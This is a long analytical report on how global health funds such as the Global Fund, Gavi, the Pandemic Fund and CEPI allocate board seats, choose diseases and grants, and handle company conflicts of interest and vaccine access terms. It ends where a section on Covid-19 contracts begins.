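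Suppose a government has pledged $300 million for the current period and paid $100 million of it by March. It paid $250 million in the previous period and $200 million in the one before. Its current giving counts as $100 million plus 80% of the unpaid $200 million, or $260 million. The three periods are weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the current one, so its weighted giving is $130 million + $75 million + $40 million = $245 million. If the total for all eligible governments is $3.5 billion, its share is 7%.

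The Global Fund's formula gives more weight to an unpaid pledge than to money the Fund has already received and spent. A pledged dollar adds 40 cents to weighted giving, while a dollar paid in the previous period adds 30. Paying early raises the 40 cents to 50, and the formula offers no other reward for prompt payment. CEPI is stricter and gives a government no vote until it has signed an agreement.

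Once the donors know each constituency's share of the money, they fill the eight seats in rounds. Any constituency with at least an eighth (12.5%) gets a seat. The donors then divide the remaining share by the number of remaining seats to set a new threshold, and every constituency that reaches it gets a seat. If none does, the seat goes to the one that comes closest. They repeat this until all the seats are full. A constituency needs at least 6% to be eligible, but if too few reach 6%, the seat goes to the one closest to it, or the donors help constituencies regroup.

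In this invented example, nine constituencies compete for the eight seats. Their shares are A 34%, B 13%, C 11%, D 10%, E 9%, F 7.5%, G 6.5%, H 5% and I 4%.

| Round | Threshold | Who gets a seat | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | A and B | 53% of the money, 6 seats |
| 2 | 53 ÷ 6 = 8.8% | C, D and E | 23%, 3 seats |
| 3 | 23 ÷ 3 = 7.7% | F, as the closest | 15.5%, 2 seats |
| 4 | 15.5 ÷ 2 = 7.75% | G, as the closest | 9%, 1 seat |
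| 5 | 9 ÷ 1 = 9% | H, or H and I together | none |

In the last round, neither donor H nor donor I reaches the 6% floor. H can take the seat because it is closer to the floor, or the two can merge and share the seat with exactly 9%. The donors say they prefer governments to group together, and donor I would prefer a shared seat to no vote.

The donors recalculate the threshold because one very large donor would otherwise put it out of reach for almost everyone else. With A at 34%, the other donors share the remaining 66% across seven seats, an average of 9.4% per seat, and only B reaches 12.5%. Each recalculation removes the surplus of donors who already have a seat.

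That surplus brings no extra votes, so A gives almost seven times as much as H but each has one vote. If the others' giving stayed the same, A could cut its weighted giving by 72% and still account for 12.5% of the smaller total. The formula therefore gives the largest donors little reason to give more. It puts the most pressure on constituencies near the bottom, such as H and I, where a modest increase can decide who sits on the board.

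The United States is in A's position. According to the Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026), it pledged $4.6 billion at the eighth replenishment, which had raised $12.64 billion by February 2026, including $1.34 billion from private donors. The American pledge was about 41% of what governments had promised, but the United States holds one of the eight donor government seats. Norway, by contrast, is one of four governments that can together block a large CEPI investment, but it shares a Global Fund vote with five other countries because its $196 million pledge there was less than 2% of the government total.

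Because past periods carry half the weight, a donor that cuts its giving loses its share slowly. France reduced its pledge by 58% in the eighth round, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. If a government paid $100 million in each of the two earlier periods and then pledged $42 million, its weighted giving before it paid anything would be $66.8 million, only 26% below the $90 million it would have had by pledging $100 million again. If it stayed at the lower level, its weighted giving would be 45% down at the next allocation and 58% down at the one after that, six years after the cut. Its share may fall by less than its weighted giving if other donors are cutting too. Japan's pledge was roughly half its previous one, according to the Japan Center for International Exchange's *FGFJ Convenes Joint Diet Task Force Meeting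 & Advisory Board Meeting* (2026). In December 2026 France still had a seat to itself, and Japan shared one with South Korea.

Because seats are reallocated slowly, a government that has one bad budget year keeps its seat, which gives it a reason to resume contributing. But the delay also means that the threat of losing a seat will do little to deter a finance ministry from a cut it wants to make this year.

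Membership can also change between allocations. A government may move to another constituency if the new one agrees and the government gives the old one three months' notice. If its departure leaves the old constituency below the threshold, the remaining members have twelve months to recruit another member or pay more, unless the next allocation is due before then.

### The $200 million route

A government that belongs to no voting constituency can join a non-voting one if it pledges at least $10 million in the current replenishment. The board created this constituency in November 2017 by converting a seat it had reserved for a Swiss citizen. The donors regard it as a place to wait for a voting seat and recommend that nobody stay longer than two replenishment cycles.

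A donor government without a place in one of the Global Fund's voting constituencies can get one in two ways. The donors prefer the informal way, in which an existing constituency agrees to take the newcomer in. No minimum contribution applies, but the parties have to consider each other "like-minded", and a constituency can decline. Alternatively, a government is guaranteed a place if it gives at least $200 million over two consecutive replenishment cycles, with at least $50 million of it in the first. Pledges count for the second cycle, so the government can take its place at the first board meeting of that cycle, before it has paid in full. The donors try to agree on which constituency it should join, and if they can't, it joins the one with the lowest donor share. Either way, a government must first sign a declaration accepting the Fund's principles and governance rules.

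The amount was controversial inside the Fund. Christoph Benn, who worked on donor relations there, told a board committee that the barriers should be low because new donors usually start small and give more over time. The donors replied that $200 million over six years was only about an eighth of what a constituency needs to reach the 6% floor. They also wanted to protect governments that had paid since the beginning.

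South Korea has moved from the non-voting donors' group to a voting constituency. A Global Fund participant list shows that its diplomats represented the non-voting donors at an earlier board meeting. In November 2025 the Global Fund (2025) announced that Korea had "maintained" its commitment and qualified to join a voting constituency, the first time this had happened since 2006. Korea pledged $100 million for 2026–2028, according to the Global Fund's *Republic of Korea*. If its previous pledge was the same, the two total $200 million. Korea joined Japan's constituency and shares its one vote out of twenty. A Japanese official is the board member and a Korean official is the alternate. Qatar has taken over the non-voting seat.

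Governments that joined earlier pay much less. Portugal pledged $1.7 million at the same summit, according to the Global Fund's list of pledges (2025). That would not qualify a newcomer even for the non-voting seat, yet Portugal shares a vote with the European Commission, Belgium, Italy and Spain. South Africa's government pledged $26.6 million and Nigeria's $15 million, but these contributions earn them no additional say because both belong to the implementer group, and no government may be in both the implementer and donor groups. The price of a seat thus depends heavily on when a government joined and whether it joined as a donor or an implementer.

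### Whether seats bring in money

The case for rewarding contributions with seats is based on the board's expectation in 2008 that governments would pay more, and sooner, to get or keep a vote. The arrangement also keeps the board at a fixed size however many donors join, which CEPI achieves only by having a separate council. No donor can buy a second vote, so recipients need not fear that one rich government will take over the board.

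There is little evidence that the prospect of a vote makes donors give more. Korea, the obvious example, was maintaining its support, and nothing published shows that it would have given less without that prospect. Only one newcomer has gained a vote this way in twenty years, although the $200 million rule dates from 2018 and takes two replenishments to satisfy. The Fund also still depends on a few donors. The seven largest provided 82% of its money on average over three replenishments, according to Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact*. Six of them are governments or European Union institutions that would be on the board under almost any formula, and the seventh is the Gates Foundation, to which the formula doesn't apply.

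Equal votes also don't guarantee equal influence. *A concept in flux*, an article on accountability in global health, reports claims that small groups of powerful states have used formal and informal channels to get their way on the Global Fund's priorities. These claims are hard to verify from outside, but a delegation that contributes a third of the money probably gets more attention than one that contributes none.

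### Gavi's independent third

Gavi's 28-member board has 18 seats for representatives, nine for independent members and one for the chief executive, who has no vote. Representatives therefore hold two thirds of the 27 votes.

Governments hold ten of the representative seats, five for donors and five for countries that receive vaccines. WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have one each. The last four go to civil society, research and technical health institutes, vaccine makers in industrialised countries and vaccine makers in developing countries. The nine independent members have no professional connection with Gavi's work, and Gavi wants the group to have skills such as investment, auditing and fundraising.

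Donor governments share five seats on Gavi's board by forming constituencies, and a government's place in its constituency depends largely on the size of its financial commitment. A government that gives more can get a better position, but each seat still has only one vote, as at the Global Fund. Positions are not permanent, and the United States has lost its seat.

A donor seat also carries less weight at Gavi. The five donor governments together have 19% of the votes, compared with 40% for the eight at the Global Fund, and the independent members outnumber them by nearly two to one. The whole board appoints new members, including the independent ones. Donors have accepted this arrangement even though Gavi asks them for $10 billion every five years. Rivers recommended independent members to the Global Fund because, in a difficult debate, the others listen to people with no constituency to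 defend, and Gavi's donors may value them for the same reason.

### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for lower-income countries to prepare for outbreaks. Its founders could study the older boards before designing their own. The fund's board has 21 votes, according to its *Governing Board*. Nine belong to contributing governments and nine to "co-investors", the countries that could receive its grants. Foundations have one vote, civil society has two, and companies have none.

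The United States, the European Commission, Germany and Italy each have a contributor seat of their own. The other five are shared:

- Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom
- France, Spain and the Netherlands
- Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore
- Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and India
- China and Saudi Arabia

The last two groups would not fit the Global Fund's division between donors and recipients. India pledged $30 million there in 2025 but had no share in a donor seat. China was still on the recipient side in 2016, although it no longer received grants, according to *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance*. Rivers had warned two years earlier that the distinction between donors and recipients was losing its meaning as such countries began to give. The Pandemic Fund has kept the distinction but lets these countries sit on the contributors' side.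 Its two chairs come from Indonesia and Rwanda.

Here is how the four boards compare, with CEPI's from the previous section:

| Votes held by | CEPI | Gavi | Global Fund | Pandemic Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing governments | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Foundations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipient governments | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Civil society and communities | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Companies | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
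| International agencies and research institutes | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent members | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 27 | 20 | 21 |

Some of the same people sit on the boards of several of these formally separate institutions. Jeffrey Graham represents the United States at both the Global Fund and the Pandemic Fund, and Anne-Claire Amprou does the same for France. The Pandemic Fund's biography of Tijana Balac Nilsen, a Norwegian diplomat, describes her as representing Norway on CEPI's board as well. Under CEPI's rules she would not formally represent anyone there, which suggests that the distinction between sitting on a board and representing a country may mean little to the governments concerned.

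### Africa's two votes

Basing seats on contributions doesn't settle how to divide votes among those who contribute little and receive much. The Global Fund gives one seat to each of WHO's six regions and a second one to Africa. Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues (2025) criticize this in the most detail in *It is time to increase Africa’s governmental representation on the governing board*, a commentary in *BMJ Global Health*. The two sub-Saharan constituencies cover 47 countries and accounted for 71% of the Fund's allocations in 2023, but they have only two of the twenty votes, or 10%. By the commentary's figures, they also account for 95% of the world's malaria deaths, 60% of its HIV deaths and 33% of its tuberculosis deaths.

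If the seven seats for recipient governments were divided in proportion to the Fund's allocations, Africa would have five. Nalugala and colleagues ask for only one more than it has now. They argue that people whose lives depend on a decision should have a proportionate part in making it, and that the extra seat would improve the Fund's results, because programmes work better and last longer when national governments feel responsible for them. The second argument is weaker, because the research they cite is about who controls programmes within a country and doesn't test whether another board seat would change that. They also report that only 57% of the money allocated to Africa for 2023–2025 goes through public financial systems. The Fund could raise that share without changing its board.

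The African Constituency Bureau, which supports the two constituencies, makes a more concrete case in *The African Constituencies are requesting two additional voting seats*. South Africa and South Sudan share a seat with 20 other countries, so one person has to speak for all 22. South Africa has seven million people living with HIV and wants to make more of its own medicines. South Sudan has a population of 11 million and little or no pharmaceutical industry, and at the time of writing only United Nations agencies had managed the Fund's grants there.

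The proposal has failed twice. In 2014 the board quickly dropped it and asked the African members for better evidence. It circulated again between October 2023 and July 2024 but never reached the board's agenda. According to Nalugala and colleagues, donors and civil society members worried about the "balance" of the board, many members didn't want a reform so close to a replenishment, and some said that the African constituencies should make better use of the seats they had. Opponents would rather strengthen the African Constituency Bureau, but the commentary argues that the Fund could do both. The example of South Africa and South Sudan supports this, since even with better staff, one vote can't represent two opposing positions.

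Other critics told the Bureau that Africans already have a voice through the community and NGO seats, or through the Eastern Mediterranean seat, which includes North Africa. They have a point. In December 2026 a Tunisian doctor held the Eastern Mediterranean seat, and a health specialist working in South Africa represented the communities. But neither speaks for a sub-Saharan government, and their successors may come from outside Africa.

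The objection about balance is weaker than it sounds, because donors would keep their veto. A motion would still need seven of the ten votes in the donor group, however many seats the implementers had. The effects would fall almost entirely within the implementer group:

| African government seats | Size of implementer group | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Allies Africa needs to block |
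|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (now) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

This assumes that everyone attends and the two-thirds rule stays as it is. A fourth seat would not make a formal block any easier than a third seat would. But under the no-objection procedure, four objections are enough to stop a motion, so four African members could do it on their own. The other implementers would lose most from either change, because each of their votes would count for less within the group. This may be one reason civil society was lukewarm. Nalugala and colleagues offer a harsher explanation, that international charities have an interest in who receives the money.

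The imbalance is even larger when measured per country. According to the 2016 article on global constitutionalism, the United States had 5% of all votes, while Burundi, which shared its seat with 19 countries, had 0.25%. Nigeria had slightly less than Burundi, although its population is many times larger. About 20 high-income countries had as many votes as about 170 others.

Nalugala and colleagues expect politics, not evidence, to settle the matter, and they advise African governments to use their resource wealth and market potential as leverage. *Is global health security worth 0.01% of our gross domestic product?* proposes a more radical solution, in which every country supports the current replenishment and the Fund moves towards assessed contributions, which are set by an agreed scale instead of by each donor. The proposal includes an overhaul of the Fund's governance. This would be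 necessary because, if Burundi and the United States both paid their assessed share, the Fund could no longer justify separate groups on the grounds that one gives and the other receives.

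## Who decides what to fund

At CEPI, scientists recommend which diseases to work on and which projects to fund, but the board decides, or one of its committees does if the sum is small enough. Staff then manage the projects and can stop them at set stages.

Together, these bodies choose the field of work (for CEPI, vaccines against epidemic diseases), the priorities within it (such as whether Lassa fever comes before Zika) and the individual grants. Contributors who never read a grant application can still have a lot of influence by helping to choose the field and the priorities, because even an excellent Zika vaccine cannot be funded through a call for Lassa vaccines.

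### How the founders settled the field

In 2016 more than 100 people from governments, foundations, companies and civil society were helping to set CEPI up, and they wanted different things from it. *Setting Strategic Objectives for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations* describes an attempt to find out what they could agree on. After 31 interviews, the researchers sent out a survey asking people to choose between alternative strategies, and 55 people completed it. Respondents preferred strategies that emphasised preparedness (testing vaccines before an outbreak) and market predictability (agreeing in advance how companies would share the risks and rewards), as long as speed and fair access also got some weight.

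The survey informed CEPI's first strategy but did not determine it. In CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016), preparedness and speed became the fundamental objectives, and market predictability was only a means. The board now sets a strategy every five years. By the time of the *2023 Annual Progress Report*, CEPI's scope had widened slightly to include antibodies as well as vaccines.

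### Why Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah

WHO had listed 11 diseases that it thought most likely to cause severe outbreaks. CEPI started from that list, but other organisations had their own, and the lists had few diseases in common. A team of experts therefore scored 12 diseases, drawn from WHO's list and one by the Foundation for Vaccine Research. A disease qualified only if it could cause an epidemic and offered companies too small a market. CEPI also had to be able to show a measurable result within one or two years. Among the diseases that qualified, the team gave most weight to feasibility, which depended on:

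- whether a candidate vaccine had protected animals, preferably ones closer to humans than mice
- whether scientists knew of a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response that indicates whether a vaccine works
- whether a workable method of manufacturing existed

The harm a disease does and its ability to spread came second. The team put five diseases in the top group, for immediate investment, and four in a middle group with unsolved technical problems. For the rest, it found no candidate ready for funding. These criteria suit a new fund that has to show results, but they favor diseases that somebody has already paid to study, so a dangerous virus can score badly because nobody has worked on it.

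The team's ranking was provisional. CEPI's Scientific Advisory Committee then made its own assessment, based on each disease's effect on public health and the feasibility of a vaccine, according to CEPI's *Programme Document* (2019). The first call opened in January 2017 for Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah. The three diseases have little in common. MERS had caused 2,040 known cases in total, Lassa fever may cause 300,000 a year, and Nipah kills up to 80% of the people who fall ill.

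The most striking omission from the call was Ebola. *Vaccines for epidemic infections and the role of CEPI* (Plotkin, 2017) compared the priorities of five organisations, including CEPI's scientific committee, and found that all of them put Ebola first. Plotkin also wrote that the committee had given priority to the filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses, alongside the three diseases in the call. He named Bundibugyo as one of the viruses that experts generally agreed people needed protection against.

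If Plotkin's account is right, CEPI's first call was narrower than its scientists' advice. CEPI may have had good reasons: one Ebola vaccine had already worked in a West African trial, and CEPI could not afford to fund every disease on the list. The scientists may also have agreed to leave the filoviruses for later. The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026 showed how much harm the gap could do, but nobody could have known in 2017 which virus would cause the next large epidemic.

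Plotkin also thought CEPI had picked hard targets. He expected funders to lose interest without an early success. He proposed replacing MERS with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that rarely kills but can cause lasting joint pain. Researchers had already tested at least four chikungunya vaccines in people. For MERS, he suggested vaccinating camels, which infect humans.

CEPI kept MERS but opened a call for chikungunya and Rift Valley fever vaccines in January 2019. By then Plotkin himself was on its scientific committee (CEPI, *Summary from SAC Proceedings*, 2018). He was right that chikungunya would be easier. American regulators licensed a vaccine in November 2023, when the leading candidates against CEPI's first three diseases were only about to enter phase 2. But chikungunya probably needed CEPI's money less, because four vaccines were already in human trials.

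### Scoring the proposals

The first call drew 33 preliminary proposals. The scientific committee selected 18 for a full review, and together they asked for more than $700 million. CEPI recruited 44 outside experts, and three to five of them assessed each proposal. As *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* explains, the reviewers estimated four probabilities: that the applicant was competent to do the work, that the vaccine could get through phase 2, that manufacturers could make enough of it quickly, and that it would suit an outbreak of the target disease. CEPI multiplied them:

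chance of a suitable vaccine = competence × feasibility × manufacturing × suitability

Here are the average scores of three proposals for the same disease, which the article leaves unnamed:

| Proposal | Competence | Feasibility | Manufacturing | Suitability | Chance of a suitable vaccine | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 94% | 87% | 93% | 81% | 62% | Yes |
| 16 | 77% | 68% | 78% | 60% | 25% | No |
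| 5 | 78% | 38% | 65% | 58% | 11% | Yes |

Because the scores are multiplied, an applicant's competence cannot make up for a vaccine that probably won't work. The reviewers also estimated whether the technology behind each vaccine would help against a disease nobody had yet seen. In a survey, members of the scientific committee gave this benefit an average weight of 28%, against 72% for the target disease. They discounted later results by 22% a year, which made a six-year project worth a third less than an equally promising four-year one.

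In August 2017 the committee recommended 14 proposals, and it considered more than their scores. It chose Proposal 5 over Proposal 16, which had more than twice the chance of success, and it also recommended the proposal with the lowest chance, 9%. The committee wanted a variety of vaccine technologies for each disease and thought some of the budgets were unrealistic.

This variety reduced the expected number of suitable vaccines only slightly, from about 5.4 for the 14 highest-scoring proposals to about 5.1 for the 14 recommended ones. These figures leave out the main benefit of variety, which is that if one technology fails, projects that use another can continue. In *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, Gouglas and Marsh (2021) compared 16 later projects and asked people about their preferences for whole portfolios.

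However, the scores were very uncertain. One recommended proposal's plausible chance of producing a suitable vaccine ranged from 9% to 81%. More than 90% of the variation in the proposals' overall value came from the reviewers' assessments, and little came from differences in the committee members' preferences. So the designers of a similar fund should probably worry more about finding good reviewers than about the exact weights.

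The reviewers may also have been too optimistic. *Prioritizing investments* cites evidence that fewer than 10% of vaccine candidates get from preclinical work to the end of phase 2. At that rate, 14 projects would produce one or two successes, not five. CEPI's 2016 plan was also optimistic. It assumed success rates of 57% for preclinical work, 72% for phase 1 and 79% for phase 2, which gives a candidate a 32% chance of passing all three.

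### From recommendation to contract

CEPI's Scientific Advisory Committee had 24 voting members in 2019, and five people from industry attended without a vote. Members serve as individuals, not for their employers. Under terms set by CEPI (2023), the committee should advise and challenge the leadership and board but has no executive function. In November 2023, for example, it told CEPI to scale back a planned initiative and start by collecting data that companies don't compete over, according to CEPI's *SAC meeting summary 1 Nov 2023* (2023).

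Under the 2016 plan, the committee was to recommend proposals for funding directly to the board. By 2019 it drew up a shortlist instead, and the chief executive then made his own recommendations to the board. He could in principle leave out a project that the committee liked, although the committee's chair attends board meetings and could object.

Once CEPI decides to fund an applicant, it examines the applicant's science, finances and legal position before negotiating a contract. The technical examination ends in "go", "conditional go" or "no-go". In an emergency, CEPI can skip the call for proposals and contract directly with a developer.

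The size of an investment determines who has to approve it. This table combines the current limits with the procedures of 2019 for projects already under way:

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| New investment up to $50 million | Executive and Investment Committee |
| New investment of $50 million to $100 million | Board |
| New investment above $100 million | Investors Council by double majority, then the board |
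| Change to a project that affects more than 5% of its budget | Chief executive, after a staff committee's review |
| Money for a project's next stage | Chief executive, after a stage review |

The Executive and Investment Committee normally has at least four board members, including the board chair, and meets monthly. Three board members are enough to make a decision, according to the terms CEPI approved in March 2026. The board can also appoint outside experts as voting members of the committee.

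Proposals in CEPI's first call asked for between $22 million and $68 million, with a median of $35 million. Under today's limits, at least half of them could be approved without a vote of the full board, and none would go to the Investors Council. This lets CEPI decide faster, but a handful of people then decide on many of the grants.

Contributors have been more concerned about deals outside the calls. According to CEPI's *Summary of Minutes of Board meeting #21* (2023), contributors told the board in March 2023 that they accepted the need for other kinds of partnership but expected a good process and clear criteria. The board said it would have to be "fully signed up" before CEPI entered any such partnership. By the end of the year CEPI had four such partnerships, with the University of Oxford, Moderna, BioNTech and the research company IQVIA.

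### Stopping a project

CEPI pays for a project in instalments. Under the 2019 procedures, a grantee reports every quarter and applies for more money every six months, and CEPI's staff usually release the money after a quick review. CEPI holds a more thorough stage review at the end of a work package, for example when a vaccine is ready to move from animals to people. The project gets no money for the next package unless the chief executive approves it. CEPI can also end a contract early, under criteria agreed with the grantee.

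In the 2016 plan, the Scientific Advisory Committee was to recommend at each stage review whether a project should continue. By 2019 that job had gone to a stage-review committee and a joint group of CEPI staff and the grantee's people. The grantee's people know the project best but also have the most reason to want it to continue. A fund that copies stage reviews would do well to include scientists who have no part in the project.

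### A vaccine within 100 days

When WHO revised its list of diseases in February 2018, its experts added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). They were trying to account for diseases that nobody had discovered yet.

CEPI was already working on the problem. In 2017 it had opened a call for platform technologies, which are methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to many diseases. Applicants had to aim for 100,000 doses within eight weeks of a decision to go ahead, according to a presentation by CEPI's then chief executive (Hatchett, 2017). By 2019 CEPI hoped such platforms would cut vaccine development to as little as 16 weeks, or 112 days.

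The 100 Days Mission is therefore less of a break with CEPI's early plans than it sounds, although the two targets may not cover exactly the same steps. It became central to the strategy for 2022–2026, which CEPI developed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The aim is to have a vaccine available for use 100 days after the alert about a new threat, with mass production to follow. Most of the work has to happen before the alert. CEPI lists five kinds of preparation:

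- prototype vaccines against representative viruses from the most dangerous families, which developers can adapt to a new relative
- clinical trial sites and laboratories with procedures already in place
- early immune markers, so that researchers need not wait the usual 14 to 21 days for a full immune response
- factories that can switch to a new vaccine within days
- networks that detect and describe new outbreaks quickly

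In the Bundibugyo outbreak, it took 80 days just to get a vaccine to the first volunteers.

Under the new aim, CEPI planned by virus family instead of by single disease, but it kept its earlier choices. In 2023 it gave priority to the families of the Lassa, MERS and Nipah viruses and to the filoviruses, which the first call had not included. It also continued to add single diseases. In late 2023 it added mpox to the priority list, with the board's agreement.

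CEPI's strategy for 2027–2031, CEPI 3.0, keeps the 100-day aim and extends it to making and delivering the vaccines. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* puts its cost at $3.6 billion. CEPI had $1.1 billion of this when it announced the plan, partly from early German pledges and partly from money that foundations had already given for existing vaccine programmes. Earlier choices will therefore determine some of the spending under the new strategy.

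The strategy also includes risks created or increased by AI among the threats to health. CEPI began moving in this direction in 2023, when it set up a biosecurity team. That year it also invested in using AI to design vaccines and predict outbreaks.

### How the Global Fund and Gavi choose

The Global Fund was created to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and recipient countries set most of the priorities within that field. The Fund first divides most of its money among countries, mainly according to how many people have the three diseases and how poor each country is. National committees of officials, charities and affected people then propose how to spend their country's share. The Technical Review Panel, a group of independent experts, judges whether each proposal is sound and can send it back for revision.

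CEPI's reviewers compare applicants who compete for the same money, while the Global Fund's panel mostly checks how well a country plans to use money already set aside for it. If Mali's proposal is weak, the panel asks for a better one rather than giving the money to a stronger applicant elsewhere. Contributors influence how the money is divided and can block grants through the board, but neither they nor the experts write the proposals.

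Gavi chooses which vaccines to add through its Vaccine Investment Strategy. About every five years, it compares vaccines it does not yet support, using criteria such as cost and the number of deaths they would prevent. Experts advise on the comparison, and the board decides. Donor governments have too few votes on the board to add a vaccine by themselves. Once the board has chosen, countries apply for the vaccines they want.

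The strategy can also move Gavi into a new field. Minutes published by Gavi (2016) show that its staff planned to use the 2018 round to consider a larger role in emerging health threats. They intended to take the method to the responsible committee first, in October 2017. This order is sensible because it is harder to bend the criteria towards a favourite before seeing the results.

| | CEPI | Global Fund | Gavi |
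|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | Board, through its five-year strategy | Fixed: HIV, tuberculosis and malaria | Board |
| Priorities | Board, on scientists' advice | Mostly recipient countries | Board, after comparing vaccines |
| Individual grants | Board or its committee, on scientists' advice; contributors also vote above $100 million | Board, after the expert panel's review | Gavi, on applications from countries |

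A research fund could not easily copy Gavi's ranking. Gavi compares vaccines that are licensed or close to it, so it can use trial results and likely prices. CEPI's reviewers had to guess whether a vaccine would work at all.

### Contributors' wishes and scientists' advice

The clearest way for a contributor to change CEPI's agenda is to earmark its contribution, as the United States did when it pledged money for Bundibugyo research. The outbreak had already made the virus urgent, so the earmark probably changed little. The European Commission helped pay for CEPI's chikungunya vaccine, but CEPI says it chose the disease based on wide consultation and its scientists' advice.

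The growing emphasis on unknown diseases is harder to interpret. In 2017, 92% of the committee members surveyed gave more weight to the target diseases than to new ones, and the rest weighted them equally. The 100-day aim later raised the priority of new diseases. Covid-19 is enough to explain this change, and many of the scientists may have changed their minds too. But the aim also appeals to funders. At the March 2023 meeting, the board's chair said it had "an immediate selling point to politicians", though she added that achieving it required a deeper understanding.

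At the same meeting, the board asked for a review of CEPI's list of diseases and told staff to look for gaps in the work on H5N1 bird flu. CEPI had earlier decided against working on influenza. The US government hosted the meeting in Washington, but the published minutes contain no sign that it pressed for the change. The chair of the scientific committee also attended.

None of these cases shows contributors forcing through a project that the scientists opposed. Apart from Plotkin's account of the filoviruses, little suggests that the board ignored advice. But CEPI publishes only summaries of the two bodies' meetings, so a disagreement between them could easily go unrecorded.

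## Companies as contributors, grantees and board members

Companies give CEPI almost no cash, but they receive much of what it spends. Vaccine makers have two of the 27 votes on Gavi's board, and Gavi buys vaccines from their industry. Drug companies, the Japanese government and foundations fund Japan's Global Health Innovative Technology Fund (GHIT), which pays for research on drugs, vaccines and tests for neglected diseases.

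Each role creates its own conflict of interest. A company that contributes money may want the fund to support that company's projects and ignore its competitors'. A company with a grant wants to control its product and the price, even though the fund paid for part of the work. A company with a board seat can influence decisions that affect its sales, or hear about them early.

### Company money at GHIT

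Companies that fund GHIT can also apply for its grants, together with partners outside Japan, so they have an interest in how it judges proposals. A committee of outside scientists selects the grants, and the companies have no seats on it. A university laboratory can therefore apply without a competing company scoring its plans.

A company could still influence GHIT without reading proposals, for example by threatening to stop contributing if GHIT dropped a disease the company cares about. But the separation removes the most direct conflict of interest and is easy to maintain, since a fund can usually find scientists who don't work for its contributors.

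CEPI has hardly needed such a rule because so few companies contribute. A drug company that contributed could, as a member of the Investors Council, vote on a large investment in its own vaccine or a competitor's, unless CEPI made it abstain. It could also ask to read its competitors' contracts. A fund that hopes for substantial company money would probably want stricter rules than CEPI's.

### The first access policy and its replacement

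CEPI's longest argument about companies is over equitable access terms, the contract conditions meant to make a funded product available and affordable to the people who need it. CEPI wants vaccines to go first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, whether or not they can pay. A company that agrees gives up some control over whom it sells to and at what price.

CEPI's board approved its first access policy on 20 February 2017, a month after CEPI launched, according to the external review of Covid-19 contracts that CEPI (2022) published. Legal experts from WHO, Wellcome and MSF helped write the policy. MSF wrote in its *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) that the policy included enforceable commitments on prices and intellectual property.

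Companies disliked the policy. CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines* reported that CEPI called it overly prescriptive and blamed it for putting off potential partners. CEPI's public statement did not name the partners or the clauses they had refused.

During 2018, CEPI wrote a new version of the policy. MSF commented on it over the summer and proposed a committee of experts to review every contract with a commercial developer. In October, at the last board meeting MSF's president attended as a member, MSF objected again. In December, the board adopted a two-page policy that MSF considered even weaker than the October draft.

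| Subject | 2017 policy | December 2018 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a licensed vaccine | CEPI sets limits | CEPI and others in global health set the price together |
| Summaries of contracts | Public "unless there is an exceptional reason not to", which the board must approve | Staff write summaries "to facilitate the board's oversight" |
| Intellectual property | Detailed commitments | Broad principles |

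*Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, a profile by campaigners who wanted the 2017 policy back, compares the price clauses. Devex quoted the clauses on summaries. The October draft no longer required board approval to withhold a summary, and the December version removed the commitment to publish one.

Companies gained room to negotiate prices, patents and supply in each contract, and CEPI gained partners that would not accept fixed terms. CEPI also argued that it could now secure access in all circumstances, not only those listed in the old policy. This argument has some force, because rules written for vaccine developers in 2017 might not have suited the makers of glass vials and vaccine ingredients that CEPI signed up in 2020 and 2021. But outsiders could no longer compare a contract with a published standard, and CEPI's negotiators could no longer tell a company that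 the rules left them no choice.

It is hard to tell how many partners the first policy drove away. MSF claimed that CEPI had never used the policy to shape its contracts. In its reply, CEPI said it had committed up to $350 million to vaccine development over the past year (*exchange of letters between MSF and CEPI*, Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2019). Most of that year came before the December vote, so either companies were signing contracts while the strict policy was in force, or CEPI had already stopped applying it.

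MSF also criticised how the board made the decision. By its count, only seven voting members were present, which would be the minimum quorum for a full board today. Gagandeep Kang and Peter Piot, whom MSF would have expected to speak up for poorer countries, were absent. CEPI replied that three members could not attend, and that it had sent everyone the text in November and asked for comments. Kang defended the new policy, telling Devex that the board had discussed it extensively and that people needed to trust CEPI's managers to negotiate well. Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who works on access to medicines, disagreed and said that an organisation working in the public interest has to disclose its terms with its partners.

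The board kept the shorter policy but made some concessions on procedure. CEPI promised to publish a summary of the access terms in its contracts by the end of March 2019, and did so. By November it had an Equitable Access Committee, which reviewed all funding agreements. MSF had proposed a similar review, but by outside experts instead of a board committee. In March 2020, MSF described itself as "cautiously optimistic".

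CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) restored some of the detail as aims for negotiators. CEPI now tries to cap the price for low- and middle-income countries at the cost of production plus an agreed percentage. If a dose costs $4 to make and the margin is 15%, the company can charge at most $4.60. CEPI also seeks the right to check the cost, because a company that overstated it by a dollar could charge $1.15 more. CEPI and Gavi should also never pay more than the lowest price the company charges any buyer in those countries. The terms still vary by contract, depending partly on the size of the investment and CEPI's bargaining power.

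### What the Covid-19 contracts required

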